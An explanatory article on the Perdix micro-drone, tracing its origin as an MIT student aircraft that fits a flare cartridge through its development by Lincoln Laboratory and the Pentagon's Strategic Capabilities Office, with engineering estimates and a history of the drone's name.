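# The Perdix micro-drone: from an MIT student project to the Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office

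## What Perdix is, how flare dispensers work, and where the name comes from

Perdix is a small, expendable drone that a fighter jet can eject in flight from its decoy flare dispenser. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) designed the first aircraft, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory adapted it for military use. The Strategic Capabilities Office (SCO), a Pentagon office that looks for new uses for existing weapons and commercial technology, funded and tested successive versions. Each drone weighs 290 grams and has a body 6.5 inches (16.5 cm) long. The drones fly in swarms, sharing information and dividing up tasks without a leader. The SCO's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, from January 2017, lists their uses as low-altitude intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, plus unspecified "other missions".

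- **2010 to 2012:** MIT students design a folding aircraft that fits inside a flare cartridge.
- **2013:** Lincoln Laboratory starts to modify it for military use.
- **September 2014:** the Air Force Test Pilot School drops Perdix from F-16s in California, the first release from a jet.
- **September 2015:** Perdix flies 90 missions in Northern Edge, a large US military exercise in Alaska.
- **October 2016:** three F/A-18 Super Hornets release 103 drones over China Lake, California.

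The dates from 2013 on come from the Strategic Capabilities Office. The dates for the student project come from *The 550 mph Firefly*, an article in MIT's aeronautics magazine by Tony Tao, the graduate student who led the team.

### The department, the laboratory and Beaver Works

Press accounts sometimes confuse the parts of MIT that worked on the drone. Fabbaloo's *Meet Perdix a 3D Printed Drone Designed to Work in Swarms* (2017) attributes the original design to researchers at Lincoln Laboratory. The Strategic Capabilities Office traces the initial design to MIT's aeronautics department, and the Department of Defense's press release on the 2016 test credits engineering students. Both official accounts agree with Tao's, and Fabbaloo also gets the name of the Pentagon office wrong, so there is little reason to prefer its version.

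The Department of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AeroAstro) teaches students and awards degrees on MIT's campus. MIT also operates Lincoln Laboratory (Owen, Klaus and colleagues at the laboratory, *Small UAS Rapid Prototyping and Evaluation Testbed*, 2018), a federally funded research and development centre. Nearly all of the laboratory is on Hanscom Air Force Base in Massachusetts, and its customers are the armed services, the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the intelligence agencies and other parts of government. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) describes the purpose of such a centre as meeting needs that the government's own staff and contractors cannot meet as well. The laboratory designs prototypes, tests them in the field and then tries to pass them on to other organisations.

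Tao describes Beaver Works as a collaboration between MIT and Lincoln Laboratory in which students design, build, test and deliver real flight vehicles for outside customers, notably the Air Force and the Navy. Students usually do this in a capstone course, which according to Design World runs for two or three semesters and starts from a mission specification that somebody else has written. In the spring of 2016, for example, the Air Force brought Beaver Works the idea of a solar-powered aircraft that might stay up indefinitely. Laboratory staff have also acted as the customer. MIT News' *Student design takes flight* describes a student aircraft much larger than Perdix, weighing 48 pounds with a ten-foot wingspan, that was to carry a Lincoln Laboratory payload for measuring antennas.

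When the student project became a military one in 2013, it moved between institutions that already shared people and customers. Tao's career shows how closely they were connected. He was an AeroAstro graduate student who wrote his master's thesis on the aircraft, and according to Lemelson-MIT's *Tony Tao*, work on the project continued at Lincoln Laboratory after the thesis.

### How a flare dispenser works

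A heat-seeking missile steers towards the infrared radiation from an aircraft's engines, and a flare gives it a hotter target. The common type of flare is a pellet of magnesium and Teflon that burns for less than ten seconds at about 2,000 °F (1,100 °C), according to the GlobalSecurity reference page *Flares*. The same dispensers eject chaff, bundles of fine fibres that confuse radar, so writers call them either flare dispensers or chaff dispensers.

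The pellet sits inside a thin aluminium case, behind a felt spacer and a small plastic end cap. The impulse cartridge, a small pyrotechnic charge, is at the other end of the case. Dozens of these cases slot into a magazine, a block of square or rectangular cells, which bolts onto a housing in or on the aircraft. A plate behind the cells, called the breech plate in the US Army's manual for the Chinook helicopter, *TM 1-1520-240-10*, carries electrical pulses to the individual cartridges.

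Either the pilot or the system's missile-warning sensors can trigger a flare. A sequencer then sends a firing pulse through the breech plate to one cartridge. The pulse sets off a charge, producing hot gas that drives a piston down the case. The piston, pellet and end cap are ejected into the airstream, while the empty case stays behind. On the ground, a safety pin cuts power to the sequencers to prevent accidental firing.

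Flares come in a few standard sizes. Elbit Systems' *Advanced spectral flares against heat-seeking missiles* lists two, 1 × 1 × 8 inches and 1 × 2 × 8 inches. A dispenser such as the older ALE-40 holds either 30 square cartridges or 15 rectangular ones, according to Military Periscope. The MIT students worked with a third, thicker size, the MJU-10/B, which Tao and Hansman (2012), in *Design and Development of a High-Altitude, In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV*, give as 7.1 × 2.4 × 1.9 inches. Its volume is only about 530 cubic centimetres, though that is roughly twice the volume of the 1 × 2 × 8 inch size and four times that of the smallest.

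Flare dispensers are of interest beyond flares because so many aircraft already carry them. The current American system is the ALE-47, made by BAE Systems. The company's brochure, *ALE-47 Airborne Countermeasures Dispenser System*, lists it as in service with every branch of the US military and more than 30 countries, on aircraft that include the F-15, F-16 and F-18 and transports such as the C-17 and C-130. Extant Aerospace's *Countermeasure System* puts the number of aircraft types at nearly 40. The dispensers are this common because flares help protect any aircraft that flies within range of a heat-seeking missile, including slow transports and helicopters.

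### What the dispenser offers a drone designer, and what it costs

Launching small drones from a fighter would ordinarily require a new pod or rack, new wiring and a long round of safety tests for each type of aircraft. A drone with the outside dimensions of a flare avoids most of that because the aircraft already has the hole, the firing circuit and the ejection charge. Defense One's *These Swarming Drones Launch from a Fighter Jet's Flare Dispensers* adds that the dispenser is one of the few places where a streamlined jet can carry expendable items at all.

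Will Roper, then the director of the SCO, made the tactical case to reporters in the summer of 2016. A fighter moves fast and is not designed to fly low and look for things, especially hidden ones. If it could drop something that would find the target, loiter and radio back, the jet could serve as a "mothership", he said in remarks that FlightGlobal printed. One drawback that enthusiasts seldom mention is that each drone takes up a dispenser cell that could have held a flare.

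The engineering drawback is greater, because the wings, motor, battery, radio and payload must all fit into a fixed half litre along with a protective case.

The students also designed the aircraft for an ejection at 300 G, or three hundred times the acceleration of gravity. At that acceleration, the 220-gram drone would briefly press on its supports like a 66-kilogram weight. If the push stayed constant along the 18 centimetres of the cartridge, it would last about a hundredth of a second and throw the drone out at about 30 metres per second. The drone's lightness does not help much, because the same charge would accelerate a lighter load harder. The flare that normally fills this slot weighs 1.1 kilograms with its case, according to Bulletpicker's *US Cartridge, Flare, IR Countermeasures, MJU-10/B*. A block of magnesium can withstand the ejection, but hinges, solder joints and a propeller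 are more fragile. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Drones Swarm Like Gnats in Navy Video*, the programme moved to Lincoln Laboratory only after the designers had proved that their folding aircraft could survive the 300-G load.

*Development of an In-Flight-Deployable Micro-UAV* (Tao and Hansman, 2016) assumes a launch from a jet at normal cruise, at 25,000 to 35,000 feet and Mach 0.8. The airflow in those conditions is too harsh for a 220-gram aircraft with its wings extended, so a protective canister stays closed around the drone after it leaves the dispenser, until it has slowed down.

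The last problem with launching a drone from a flare dispenser is the cold. Dispensers are unheated because flares don't need heat. At 30,000 feet the air averages around −44 °C, and batteries deliver much less of their charge at that temperature. Roper drew a contrast with hobby drones, whose buyers, he told Defense One, "probably don't need something that works at minus-40".

Roper also said that the dispenser's size and lack of temperature control helped the SCO narrow the broad idea of expendable swarming drones to a specific project. But according to Tao, the dispenser was already the preferred launch platform in the students' commission of 2010 to 2012, and the SCO was created only in 2012, so the idea of using it did not originate there. The simplest way to reconcile the two accounts is that the SCO looked for a drone that met its constraints and found that MIT had one.

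### Daedalus's nephew

*Perdix* means "partridge" in both Greek and Latin. The best-known version of the story behind the name is in Book 8 of Ovid's *The Metamorphoses* (translated by A. S. Kline, 2000). In it, Daedalus, the craftsman who built the Labyrinth, is burying his son Icarus when a partridge pokes its head out of a muddy ditch and cackles with joy.

The bird had once been Daedalus's nephew, a quick learner whose mother sent him to Daedalus as a pupil when he was twelve. The boy invented the saw by cutting a row of teeth into a strip of metal, copying the backbone of a fish. He then invented the compass for drawing circles by joining two iron arms at a pivot. Daedalus was jealous, so he threw the boy off Minerva's citadel, the Acropolis of Athens, and claimed that he had fallen. Minerva, whom the Greeks called Athena, caught him in mid-air and turned him into a partridge.

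The boy's name is less settled than the Pentagon's summary suggests. Kline calls him Talus and gives the name Perdix to his mother. In an older verse translation hosted online by the University of Missouri–Kansas City, the boy himself is Perdix. Ovid names neither of them in the Latin. He says only that the bird kept the name it had before, and the translators supply different names. Other ancient writers differ in the same way. In Apollodorus's *Library*, the boy is Talos, his mother is Perdix, and the model for the saw is a snake's jawbone. In Hyginus's *Fabulae*, the boy is Perdix. Neither version includes a rescue, and in Apollodorus the Athenians find the body and put Daedalus on trial.

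The Strategic Capabilities Office's fact sheet therefore follows Ovid's plot, but calls the boy Perdix and replaces the citadel with a tower. The office compares the drone to the falling student, whom Athena saved by turning him into a small bird, because the drone must also quickly learn to fly once a fighter has released it. "Learn" is figurative here. Roper told Defense One that after release the drone wakes up, stabilises and sets up links with the others in its swarm. The comparison is still reasonable, since both the boy and the drone get their wings only after they have started to fall.

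Ovid also writes that the partridge flies low over the ground and does not perch or nest in high places. The older translation includes the reason, that the bird is "mindful of its former fall". The office did not use this detail, which suits a low-altitude surveillance drone but not the students' aircraft, which was supposed to monitor the environment from 30,000 feet.

### Who chose the name, and the other Locust

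This evidence is too thin to show that the military sponsors picked the name, and no published account identifies who chose it or when.

The MIT sources mostly suggest that the name Perdix did not come from the students. Tao wrote that the finished aircraft was "christened 'Locust'", and Lemelson-MIT, which gave him a prize in 2017, used the same name. The abstract of the June 2012 report uses neither name, only "micro-UAV" (unmanned aerial vehicle). The file of the 2016 paper has LOCUST in its title. However, an archived page from the Beaver Works website is headed "Project Perdix" and has "capstone" in its address, which could mean that the course itself went by that name. But the archived copy dates from 12 January 2017, three days after the Pentagon announced the 103-drone test, when Beaver Works had good reason to use the name that people were searching for. Smithsonian magazine's writer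 also applies the name in hindsight, calling the student aircraft of 2010 "the first Perdix drone".

The name was public by March 2016, when the *Washington Post* published video of the drones and called them Perdix. The project most likely took the name when it moved to Lincoln Laboratory in 2013, or some time afterwards, and people later used it for the earlier work too. This is an inference from who used which name, and a single dated memo could disprove it.

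The students' name for the drone, LOCUST, causes a second confusion because the US Navy also had a LOCUST programme. The Office of Naval Research's *LOCUST* (2015), an April press release, expands the name as Low-Cost UAV Swarming Technology. That programme also launched swarms of cheap drones, but it used the Coyote, which was about a metre long. The Navy planned to launch 30 of them from a ship in 2016 and spoke of overwhelming an adversary, whereas the SCO spoke of surveillance. The Pentagon may have dropped the students' name to avoid the clash, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

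## The student aircraft built at MIT, 2010 to 2012

Locust was the second aircraft that Beaver Works asked MIT students to build. R. John Hansman, the professor who led both projects, described them in the department's annual magazine, MIT AeroAstro (2012). The projects began when one of Lincoln Laboratory's directors came to the department looking for ways for the campus, the laboratory and the Air Force to work together more. For the first project, the department merged its undergraduate and graduate aircraft design classes and extended the course to two semesters. The students had $50,000 and until the end of spring to build the ten-foot antenna-measuring aircraft, and they completed it.

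In the second, harder brief, the customers wanted a small, expendable drone that a full-size aircraft could release at 30,000 feet (about 9,100 metres) and that would then fly itself for an hour while monitoring the environment. Tao (2012), the master's thesis from the project, gives the aim as maximum endurance for a "small atmospheric sensing payload". Lincoln Laboratory and the Air Force paid for the work under contract, according to the funding note on Tao and Hansman's 2016 paper. Hansman's article gives no budget for it.

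Published accounts disagree about when the project began. Smithsonian magazine says students conceived and built the first aircraft in 2010, while the news site Vice dates the invention to 2011. The academic calendar explains most of the difference. MIT News places the antenna aircraft in the 2009–10 academic year, so the class that followed it began in the autumn of 2010. Tao finished a bachelor's degree at Pennsylvania State University that year, according to Lemelson-MIT, and could hardly have led an MIT team earlier. The students spent their first semester on design and flew their first models in January 2011. They therefore conceived the aircraft in 2010 and built it in 2011, a few months later than Smithsonian says.

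### Fitting an aircraft into a flare case

The size of the flare determined most of the layout. The brief specified an aircraft that would fit a cartridge of 2 × 2.5 × 7 inches, and the MJU-10/B flare that the students worked from measures 49 × 62 × 180 mm. Their aircraft was 6.6 inches (168 mm) long, leaving 12 mm for the protective case. Its wingspan was 11.8 inches (300 mm), so the wings had to fold. A one-piece wing would have stuck out of the cartridge by 120 mm even if it had turned to lie along the body.

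Tao and his team used tandem wings, two pairs set one behind the other. This layout suits a narrow cartridge. No wing panel can be longer than the cartridge or wider than the space inside it, and a second pair adds lifting area without requiring larger panels. The rear pair also serves as a tail, which would otherwise need its own space and hinges.

The rear wing carried the control surfaces, or elevons. Moving both elevons the same way pitches the nose up or down, and moving them in opposite directions rolls the aircraft. Folding complicates this because the actuator has to move a surface on a wing that folds for storage. Tao and Hansman describe a mechanism that engages the elevons automatically as the rear wing unfolds. A battery powered a pusher propeller mounted behind the body.

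Everything had to survive the ejection. Force is mass times acceleration, so at 300 G a 220-gram aircraft bears

0.22 kg × 300 × 9.81 m/s² ≈ 650 newtons.

The same multiplication applies to each part, so a 10-gram sensor would pull on its mounting like a 3-kilogram weight. Strengthening a mounting with more material also adds mass, which increases the load on whatever holds that mounting in place. This is one reason to build such an aircraft from Kevlar and carbon fibre, which are strong for their weight. The students used Kevlar for the body and carbon fibre for the wings.

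Nobody sold an autopilot small enough to fit, so the students designed their own circuit board by adapting an existing design from Aurora Flight Sciences, an aircraft company, with help from Aurora and Lincoln Laboratory. They also spent part of the first semester testing how much charge batteries would deliver in the cold at high altitude.

### Very small wings in thin air

The students designed the aircraft to stay over one spot in a wind of 30 metres per second (67 mph), which meant flying into the wind at the same speed. Jet stream winds can be much stronger, so the aircraft could not have held its position on every day of the year.

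The speed requirement reduces the wing area the aircraft needs. Air at 30,000 feet is about 37% as dense as at sea level, so a given wing produces proportionally less lift at the same speed. But lift also rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft that has to fly at 30 m/s needs much less wing than one that cruises at 15 m/s.

The wings then run into trouble because they are so small. Engineers describe the flow over a wing by its Reynolds number,

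Re = v × c / ν,

where v is the airspeed, c is the chord (the distance from the wing's front edge to its back edge) and ν is the kinematic viscosity of the air, roughly how syrupy the air is for its density. An airliner's wing works at Reynolds numbers in the tens of millions. Tao gives a range of 30,000 to 80,000 for Locust. To get a feel for this, take a chord of 3.3 centimetres, which would fit in the case, and a speed of 30 m/s. The Reynolds number comes to about 30,000 at 30,000 feet and a little under 70,000 at sea level, so one small wing covers most of Tao's range just by changing altitude.

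At these Reynolds numbers, air tends to separate from the wing. The thin layer of air next to the surface starts out laminar, flowing in smooth sheets. On a large, fast wing it soon becomes turbulent, which helps it stay attached by mixing in faster-moving air from above. On a small, slow wing the layer can stay laminar for too long and separate before it becomes turbulent. Once turbulent, it may reattach further along the wing, trapping a pocket of slow air underneath. Selig (2003), in lectures on designing wing sections for low Reynolds numbers, calls these pockets laminar separation bubbles and describes them as the main reason that small, slow wings perform worse than larger ones.

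Tao therefore developed a series of airfoils, or wing cross-sections, for this range instead of shrinking one from a larger aircraft. Students also had to be able to make them. On a chord of 3.3 centimetres, an error of one per cent is a third of a millimetre, about the thickness of a business card. An airfoil that performs well in simulation is of little use if an error that size in the mould makes the flow separate. Tao and Hansman report that separation affected how well the aircraft could be controlled, and that they accounted for manufacturing limits in the airfoil design to prevent it.

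### One launch, from ejection to powered flight

In the planned mission, the host jet is cruising at Mach 0.8 when the dispenser's charge ejects the closed case containing the folded drone. The speed of sound at 30,000 feet is about 303 m/s, so the case enters the airstream at roughly 242 m/s.

A box moving at that speed would tend to tumble, so Locust's case trails a streamer. The streamer's drag pulls from behind, which keeps the case pointing one way and slows it to about 40 m/s.

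The case stays shut until then because of the force of the air. The pressure of oncoming air on a surface, called dynamic pressure, is

q = ½ρv²,

where ρ is the density of the air. At 30,000 feet, where the density is about 0.46 kilograms per cubic metre, q is about 13,500 pascals at 242 m/s and about 370 pascals at 40 m/s. Slowing to a sixth of the original speed cuts the pressure about 37-fold. For half a wing 15 centimetres long and 3 wide, caught broadside as it swings open, that is the difference between a push of around 60 newtons and one of less than 2. A hinge that could take the larger force would be far heavier than one built for the smaller.

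This calculation treats the altitude as constant although the case is falling, but the error is small. If 40 m/s is close to the case's steady falling speed under its streamer, the case brakes in only a few seconds and falls roughly 100 metres in that time, over which the air gets about one per cent denser.

The case then opens, the drone comes free and its wings unfold. As the rear wing swings into place, it connects to its controls and the propeller starts to turn. The drone is still falling, but its speed of 40 m/s is above the 30 m/s it needs to hold its position in the design wind, so it has enough airspeed to pull out of the fall and level off. The autopilot then flies the drone while it takes measurements and radios them to the aircraft that dropped it or to people on the ground.

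### What the students tested

The first models, in January 2011, were foam and balsa wood gliders. They had trouble with lateral stability, the tendency of an aircraft to right itself after a roll or a sideways slip. The students fixed the problem by changing the rear wing.

That spring they built a version twice the final size and flew it by radio control. It was large enough to carry an ordinary commercial autopilot, so they could work on the control software while they waited for their miniature circuit board. But a wing twice the size has twice the Reynolds number at the same speed, so a good flight by the large model was weak evidence about airflow over the small one.

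The students made moulds, built a full-scale prototype and tested it in the department's 1938 Wright Brothers Wind Tunnel, where they found a laminar separation bubble. MIT AeroAstro attributes the bubble to manufacturing tolerances in the very thin wing. The students designed a new wing that eliminated the bubble and raised the aircraft's lift-to-drag ratio above 10. Gliders achieve ratios several times higher, but this is a good result for an aircraft with four short folding wings at these Reynolds numbers.

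The students built a parallel series of prototypes only to refine how the wings unfolded. Over the summer, a smaller group continued through MIT's undergraduate research programme and built complete aircraft that could unfold and fly, along with the protective canister. They fired them from a launcher at Lincoln Laboratory to test whether they could withstand the 300 G load. Hansman's article reports the firings but not the result. The clearest published account of the result is Smithsonian magazine's statement that the design survived, which fits with what the students did next.

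The students dropped the canister from a balloon, and the aircraft came out, unfolded and recovered from its fall under radio control. This was the project's most complete test because it combined the opening, the unfolding and the start of flight. It was also much gentler than a real launch, because a balloon drifts with the wind and the canister began its fall at almost no airspeed. A freely falling object reaches 40 m/s after about 80 metres, so a balloon drop can reproduce the speed at which the canister should open, but not the earlier plunge into a 242 m/s airstream. A person also flew the aircraft, whereas the brief called for it to fly itself.

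By July 2012 the team was still refining the autopilot and preparing to eject the drone from a Lincoln Laboratory test aircraft. The same article lists Locust as one of two vehicles that Beaver Works had successfully "designed and delivered". That description is fair for a class project, since the students had shown that the airframe worked and had tried each risky mechanical step on its own or in a short sequence. But the drone had not yet flown autonomously after release from an aircraft.

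### Could it have flown for an hour?

Tao and Hansman label Locust's best-known performance figure, 45 minutes of level flight at 30,000 feet with a 10-gram payload, as an estimate. No test in the student project kept the aircraft at that height for anything close to that long. The lift-to-drag ratio, by contrast, came from the wind-tunnel work.

The estimate is plausible. A 220-gram aircraft weighs 2.2 newtons, so with a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 it has 0.22 newtons of drag. Overcoming that drag at 30 m/s takes about 6.5 watts, or roughly 5 watt-hours over 45 minutes. If the motor and propeller waste half of the energy supplied, the battery has to deliver 10 watt-hours. A good lithium battery of the time with that capacity would have weighed between 50 and 70 grams, a quarter to a third of the aircraft's weight. This calculation omits the power used by the electronics and, more importantly,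 the effect of cold. A battery that loses a third of its capacity at −44 °C would also cut the flight time by a third.

Tao and Hansman also expected the drone to fly longer at lower altitudes, because the air there is denser. In denser air, the same wing can support the aircraft at a lower speed, and overcoming the same drag at a lower speed takes less power. Near sea level, the aircraft could fly about 1.6 times slower than at 30,000 feet, which would extend its flight time from 45 minutes to more than 70. At that speed, however, it could not hold its position in a 30 m/s wind.

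Even so, 45 minutes is less than the hour in the brief, though the gap may matter less than it seems because the aircraft could also glide. The 2016 paper gives a glide endurance of up to 45 minutes, depending on the height of release, which also agrees with the wind-tunnel figure. An aircraft with a lift-to-drag ratio of 10 descends one metre for every ten it moves forward, so at 30 m/s it sinks at 3 m/s and takes about 50 minutes to come down from 30,000 feet. A drone that used most of its battery at altitude and then glided down could have stayed in the air for well over an hour if it kept enough charge for its controls and radio. That could have satisfied the customers only if they would accept some of the hour's measurements from below 30,000 feet.

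### The prize and the next project

In 2017 Tao won a $15,000 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize in the transport inventions category for Locust and a separate system for making aircraft parts on demand. MIT News' *Collegiate inventors awarded 2017 Lemelson-MIT Student Prize* says the drone folds to the size of a dollar bill. This is about right for its outline, but the folded drone and its case are nearly five centimetres thick.

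Lemelson-MIT's profile of Tao adds that Locust "can fly in swarms". But the abstracts of the thesis and the 2016 paper describe a single drone with a sensor, and Hansman's 2012 article doesn't mention several of them working together. By the time of the prize, the Pentagon had publicised its test with 103 Perdix drones, and the profile probably attributes to the student design an ability that came later.

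Beaver Works students went on to Firefly, a rocket-powered drone meant to fly at Mach 0.8 for at least five minutes at 35,000 feet or higher. Warwick's *MIT Develops Mach 0.8 Rocket Mini-Drone* presents it as the next challenge for the partnership behind Perdix. Firefly was meant to protect larger jets by acting as a "smart missile flare", according to *Bradford Jokubaitis*, a student's project page from MIT SuperUROP.

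## How Lincoln Laboratory and the Strategic Capabilities Office developed the drone

Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, created the Strategic Capabilities Office in the summer of 2012, while the MIT students were preparing Locust for its first release from an aircraft. The office's job was to work out how to counter growing threats from China and Russia, according to *Pentagon Office Plans Drone Swarms*, UAS Vision's reprint of a March 2016 *Washington Post* article. Carter called the office "essentially built around one smart guy", Will Roper, a physicist who had worked on missile defence.

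In March 2016 the office still had only six full-time government employees and about 20 contractors, but Carter requested $902 million for its fiscal year 2017 budget, which began in October 2016. That was 18 times the office's first budget, which must therefore have been about $50 million. The office was too small to build much itself, so it paid others to do it, including Lincoln Laboratory, which built Perdix.

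The office shared a building in Virginia with DARPA, the Pentagon's much older and better-known research agency, which spends about $3 billion a year looking for inventions that could transform warfare. Roper compared his office's ideas to a football team's "trick plays". One project adapted a Navy air-defence missile to hit ships. In the CSIS interview *The Past, Present, and Future of AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024), Roper said DARPA could work on technology a decade or more away, while he needed things much closer to delivery.

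Almost everything the office did was secret until February 2016, when Carter, by then secretary of defense, previewed the 2017 budget. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he disclosed several of the office's projects, including swarming micro-drones that a fighter had launched at Mach 0.9. Some people in the Pentagon wondered whether he had revealed classified information. Roper said that Carter had sought approval first, and that the point was to get the attention of potential adversaries, because "you can't deter wars if everything is behind" closed doors. The office's wish to impress rivals is a reason to read its public statements about Perdix with some care.

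The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2016), from the same month, also lists demonstrations of the "PERDIX Micro UAV" among the office's work for 2015, so the name was in an official document a month before the *Post* published its video.

### Why Perdix suited the office

Perdix launched from the aircraft's existing flare dispenser and used almost entirely off-the-shelf components. Roper told Defense One in September 2016 that every piece had a part number, so anyone could order the parts and build one. The main custom part was the outer shell, which Lincoln Laboratory designed and 3D-printed.

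Roper conceded that the Pentagon could build a better version of each component, but objected that its version might be out of date in a year or two, while phone makers would keep improving theirs at their own expense. This is a good argument for using commercial processors and batteries, but it is weaker when it comes to surviving ejection from a flare dispenser, which no phone maker tests for.

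Commercial parts caused problems in the early drones. A significant number failed to communicate after release or stopped working in the cold, according to Air Force Magazine's *Perdix Program Could be DOD's Pathfinder to Progressive Projects*, a mid-2017 interview with Roper. The parts also varied, so no two drones weighed or flew quite the same. Lincoln Laboratory's design had to correct for this in software, which adjusted for each drone's differences as it fell. Some of what the programme saved on hardware therefore went into software and testing.

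Perdix was also cheap enough to lose, so its designers didn't have to work out how to recover it. Roper made the general case for such systems again at CSIS in 2024. He argued that China and Russia were becoming able to match America's most expensive weapons, so the military also needed "sacrificial pawns" that it could network with its aircraft and ships and afford to lose. An enemy that shoots down a cheap drone with an expensive missile spends more than the drone cost.

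Even an expendable drone has to threaten something, or the enemy can ignore it. In the same interview, Roper made this point about much larger uncrewed jets, which he said must be cheap enough to be expendable but not so cheap that they stop being credible. For a 290-gram drone, credibility is harder to achieve than expendability. In mid-2017, after six generations of the drone, he told Air Force Magazine that the team could "start thinking about payloads". Surveillance would remain a staple, but he would not describe the other uses.

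Roper put the programme's cost at about $20 million in March 2016, without saying which years that covered. The budget papers don't show whether he was right, because they combine funding for Perdix with funding for MALD-X, an improved version of an air-launched decoy. The two projects shared $14.3 million in fiscal 2015 and $27.4 million in 2016. None of the official accounts gives a price per drone, although the argument that the drones are expendable depends on it.

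### The handover of 2013

The official accounts of the handover give little more than its date. Neither the Department of Defense nor the Strategic Capabilities Office mentions who paid for the laboratory's first year of work, whether Roper's office asked for it, or how the office heard about the students' aircraft.

Roper may have already known about the drone. He was on Lincoln Laboratory's technical staff from 2006 until May 2012, a few months before he took over the new office, and the laboratory was one of the students' customers. However, he spent those years on assignment to the Missile Defense Agency, so he may not have heard of a student drone. The laboratory could equally have offered the project to the new office, since part of its job is to find military customers for its prototypes. No published account settles the question.

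The drone's shape changed less than its purpose, which went from sensing the atmosphere to looking for things on the ground or at sea. It also no longer needed a jet, because troops could throw it or launch it with a device like a slingshot.

The table compares the two aircraft. The student figures come from Tao, Hansman and MIT AeroAstro, and the sixth-generation figures come mainly from the office's fact sheet.

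| | Student aircraft, 2012 | Sixth generation, January 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 220 g | 290 g |
| Wingspan | 11.8 in (300 mm) | 11.8 in (300 mm) |
| Body length | 6.6 in (168 mm) | 6.5 in (165 mm) |
| Airspeed | 30 m/s (58 knots), to hold position in the design wind | 40 to 60 knots |
| Endurance | 45 minutes, estimated for level flight at 30,000 feet with a 10 g payload | more than 20 minutes, conditions not given |
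| Body | Kevlar | injection-moulded, material not given |
| Wings | carbon fibre | material not given |
| Main use | atmospheric sensing by one aircraft | low-altitude surveillance by swarms |

The wingspan did not change, and the body shrank by about three millimetres. The tandem wings also stayed. *Design and Flight Test of a Tube-Launched Unmanned Aerial Vehicle* (2024), a report by a student team at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, describes Perdix as having two pairs of folding wings. Lincoln Laboratory evidently kept the students' layout but made the drone's contents heavier.

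The *Post* gave the drone's weight as about a pound (454 grams), more than 50% above the fact sheet's figure. That weight may have included the canister. The *Post* also described the propellers as an inch wide, while the fact sheet gives 2.6 inches, so both of the newspaper's figures could be a reporter's estimates.

### What 70 extra grams cost

A heavier aircraft with the same wings has to fly faster to stay up, by the square root of the increase in weight. It also has more drag to overcome, in direct proportion to its weight if the lift-to-drag ratio stays the same. Power is drag times speed, so the power needed for level flight rises by

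(290 / 220)^1.5 ≈ 1.5.

With the same battery, the students' 45 minutes at 30,000 feet would become about 30.

Flying low makes up for the loss. The students' aircraft could have flown at about 18 m/s near sea level, and the extra weight raises that to 21 m/s (41 knots). This is almost exactly the bottom of the published speed range, which suggests that the wing area also stayed about the same. At that speed, the same calculation gives an endurance of nearly 50 minutes.

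The fact sheet gives only "more than 20". Both figures could be right, because one is a minimum and the other is extrapolated from an estimate for a different aircraft. Flying at 60 knots instead of 40 would drain the battery much sooner, as would cold and the radios and processors that a swarm needs but a lone weather sensor does not.

The Embry-Riddle team avoided the problem by launching its drone from a bigger tube, a canister 42 centimetres long and 12 wide that is normally used to drop submarine-detecting buoys. The team puts the drone's endurance at up to 83 minutes. Perdix could not be enlarged in this way and still launch from the flare dispenser.

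### The generations

The office numbered its versions of Perdix in generations. Roper said a new one came about every six or seven months, with changes to both hardware and software. The office went through six generations between 2013 and October 2016, which fits that pace.

Very little is public about the first three generations. Roper showed reporters the fourth in September 2016, along with its carbon-fibre canister. The drone had a 3D-printed body and a small grey propeller at the back. According to the *Post*, the canisters used in Alaska in 2015 came down on parachutes, whereas the students had used a streamer. Nobody has published which generation flew there. There is no public description of the fifth generation.

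The sixth version had an improved canister and an injection-moulded body. 3D printing suits a design that changes twice a year, because a new shape needs only a new file. Injection moulding requires an expensive metal mould, but each body is then quick and cheap to make and closely matches the others. Switching to it makes sense for a team that expects to build many drones and has mostly stopped changing their shape.

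The office planned a seventh generation with longer endurance and more processing power. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2017) describes the first steps, which were mostly studies of how fast and stable the drone should be, how long it should fly, and what battery and motor it would need. The drone was to work with several kinds of host aircraft.

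The plan also included developing the technology to collect images and send them back to the host. This is a little surprising, because the office counted surveillance missions among the Perdix flights of 2015. The earlier drones may have carried simpler sensors, kept their images on board, or flown surveillance patterns without producing useful pictures. The answer is not in the public documents, and it makes a large difference to how close Perdix was to being useful.

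### Was it the sixth generation or the seventh?

In September 2016, Defense One reported Roper as saying that the programme was on its seventh generation. Four months later, the office's fact sheet said the drone was on its sixth generation and "Gen 7" was still in development.

The fact sheet is almost certainly right about the aircraft. The 103 drones released in October 2016 were sixth-generation, and in mid-2017 Roper still expected the seventh-generation designs to be finished by the end of that summer. The 2017 budget papers show no money for the seventh generation before fiscal 2017, which had not yet begun when Roper spoke to reporters, so a seventh-generation drone could hardly have been flying by then.

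Roper was probably talking about the version his team was starting to design, but the article does not quote his exact words. The versions are easy to confuse because the office was testing one model, designing the next and showing an older one on camera.

### Reliability, and a thousand drones

In Pentagon usage, a transition is when a military service takes over a prototype and starts paying for it. *William Roper* (Nicholas, 2016), a summary of a trade magazine's report, presents Perdix's transition to the Air Force by the end of fiscal 2017 as settled. Roper himself was more cautious, saying that "the real question" would be whether the drone was ready by then, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Office Amassing Flight Tests Of Expendable Micro UAV*.

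His condition was that Perdix be reliable. The Air Force needed a reliability rating it could plan around, and getting one would take many drops from aircraft. He told Defense One that Perdix would be "not a good match" if the rating was low and a pilot had to find a target quickly.

Air Force Magazine reported that more than 90 per cent of the drones survived their release in October 2016. That was a big improvement on the early versions, but one test of 103 drones is not enough to measure reliability precisely. If 90 per cent of about 100 drones work, their true reliability could easily be anywhere from 83 to 94 per cent. The drones also have to do more than survive, and the test conditions of Mach 0.6 and −10 °C were milder than those of the students' planned launch.

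Roper's two aims for the programme conflicted when it came to measuring reliability. A new generation every six months keeps the parts current, but each new canister or body can fail in new ways, so drops of the old model are weaker evidence of how the new one will perform. To give the Air Force a firm failure rate, the office would have had to pause improvements and drop a few hundred identical drones.

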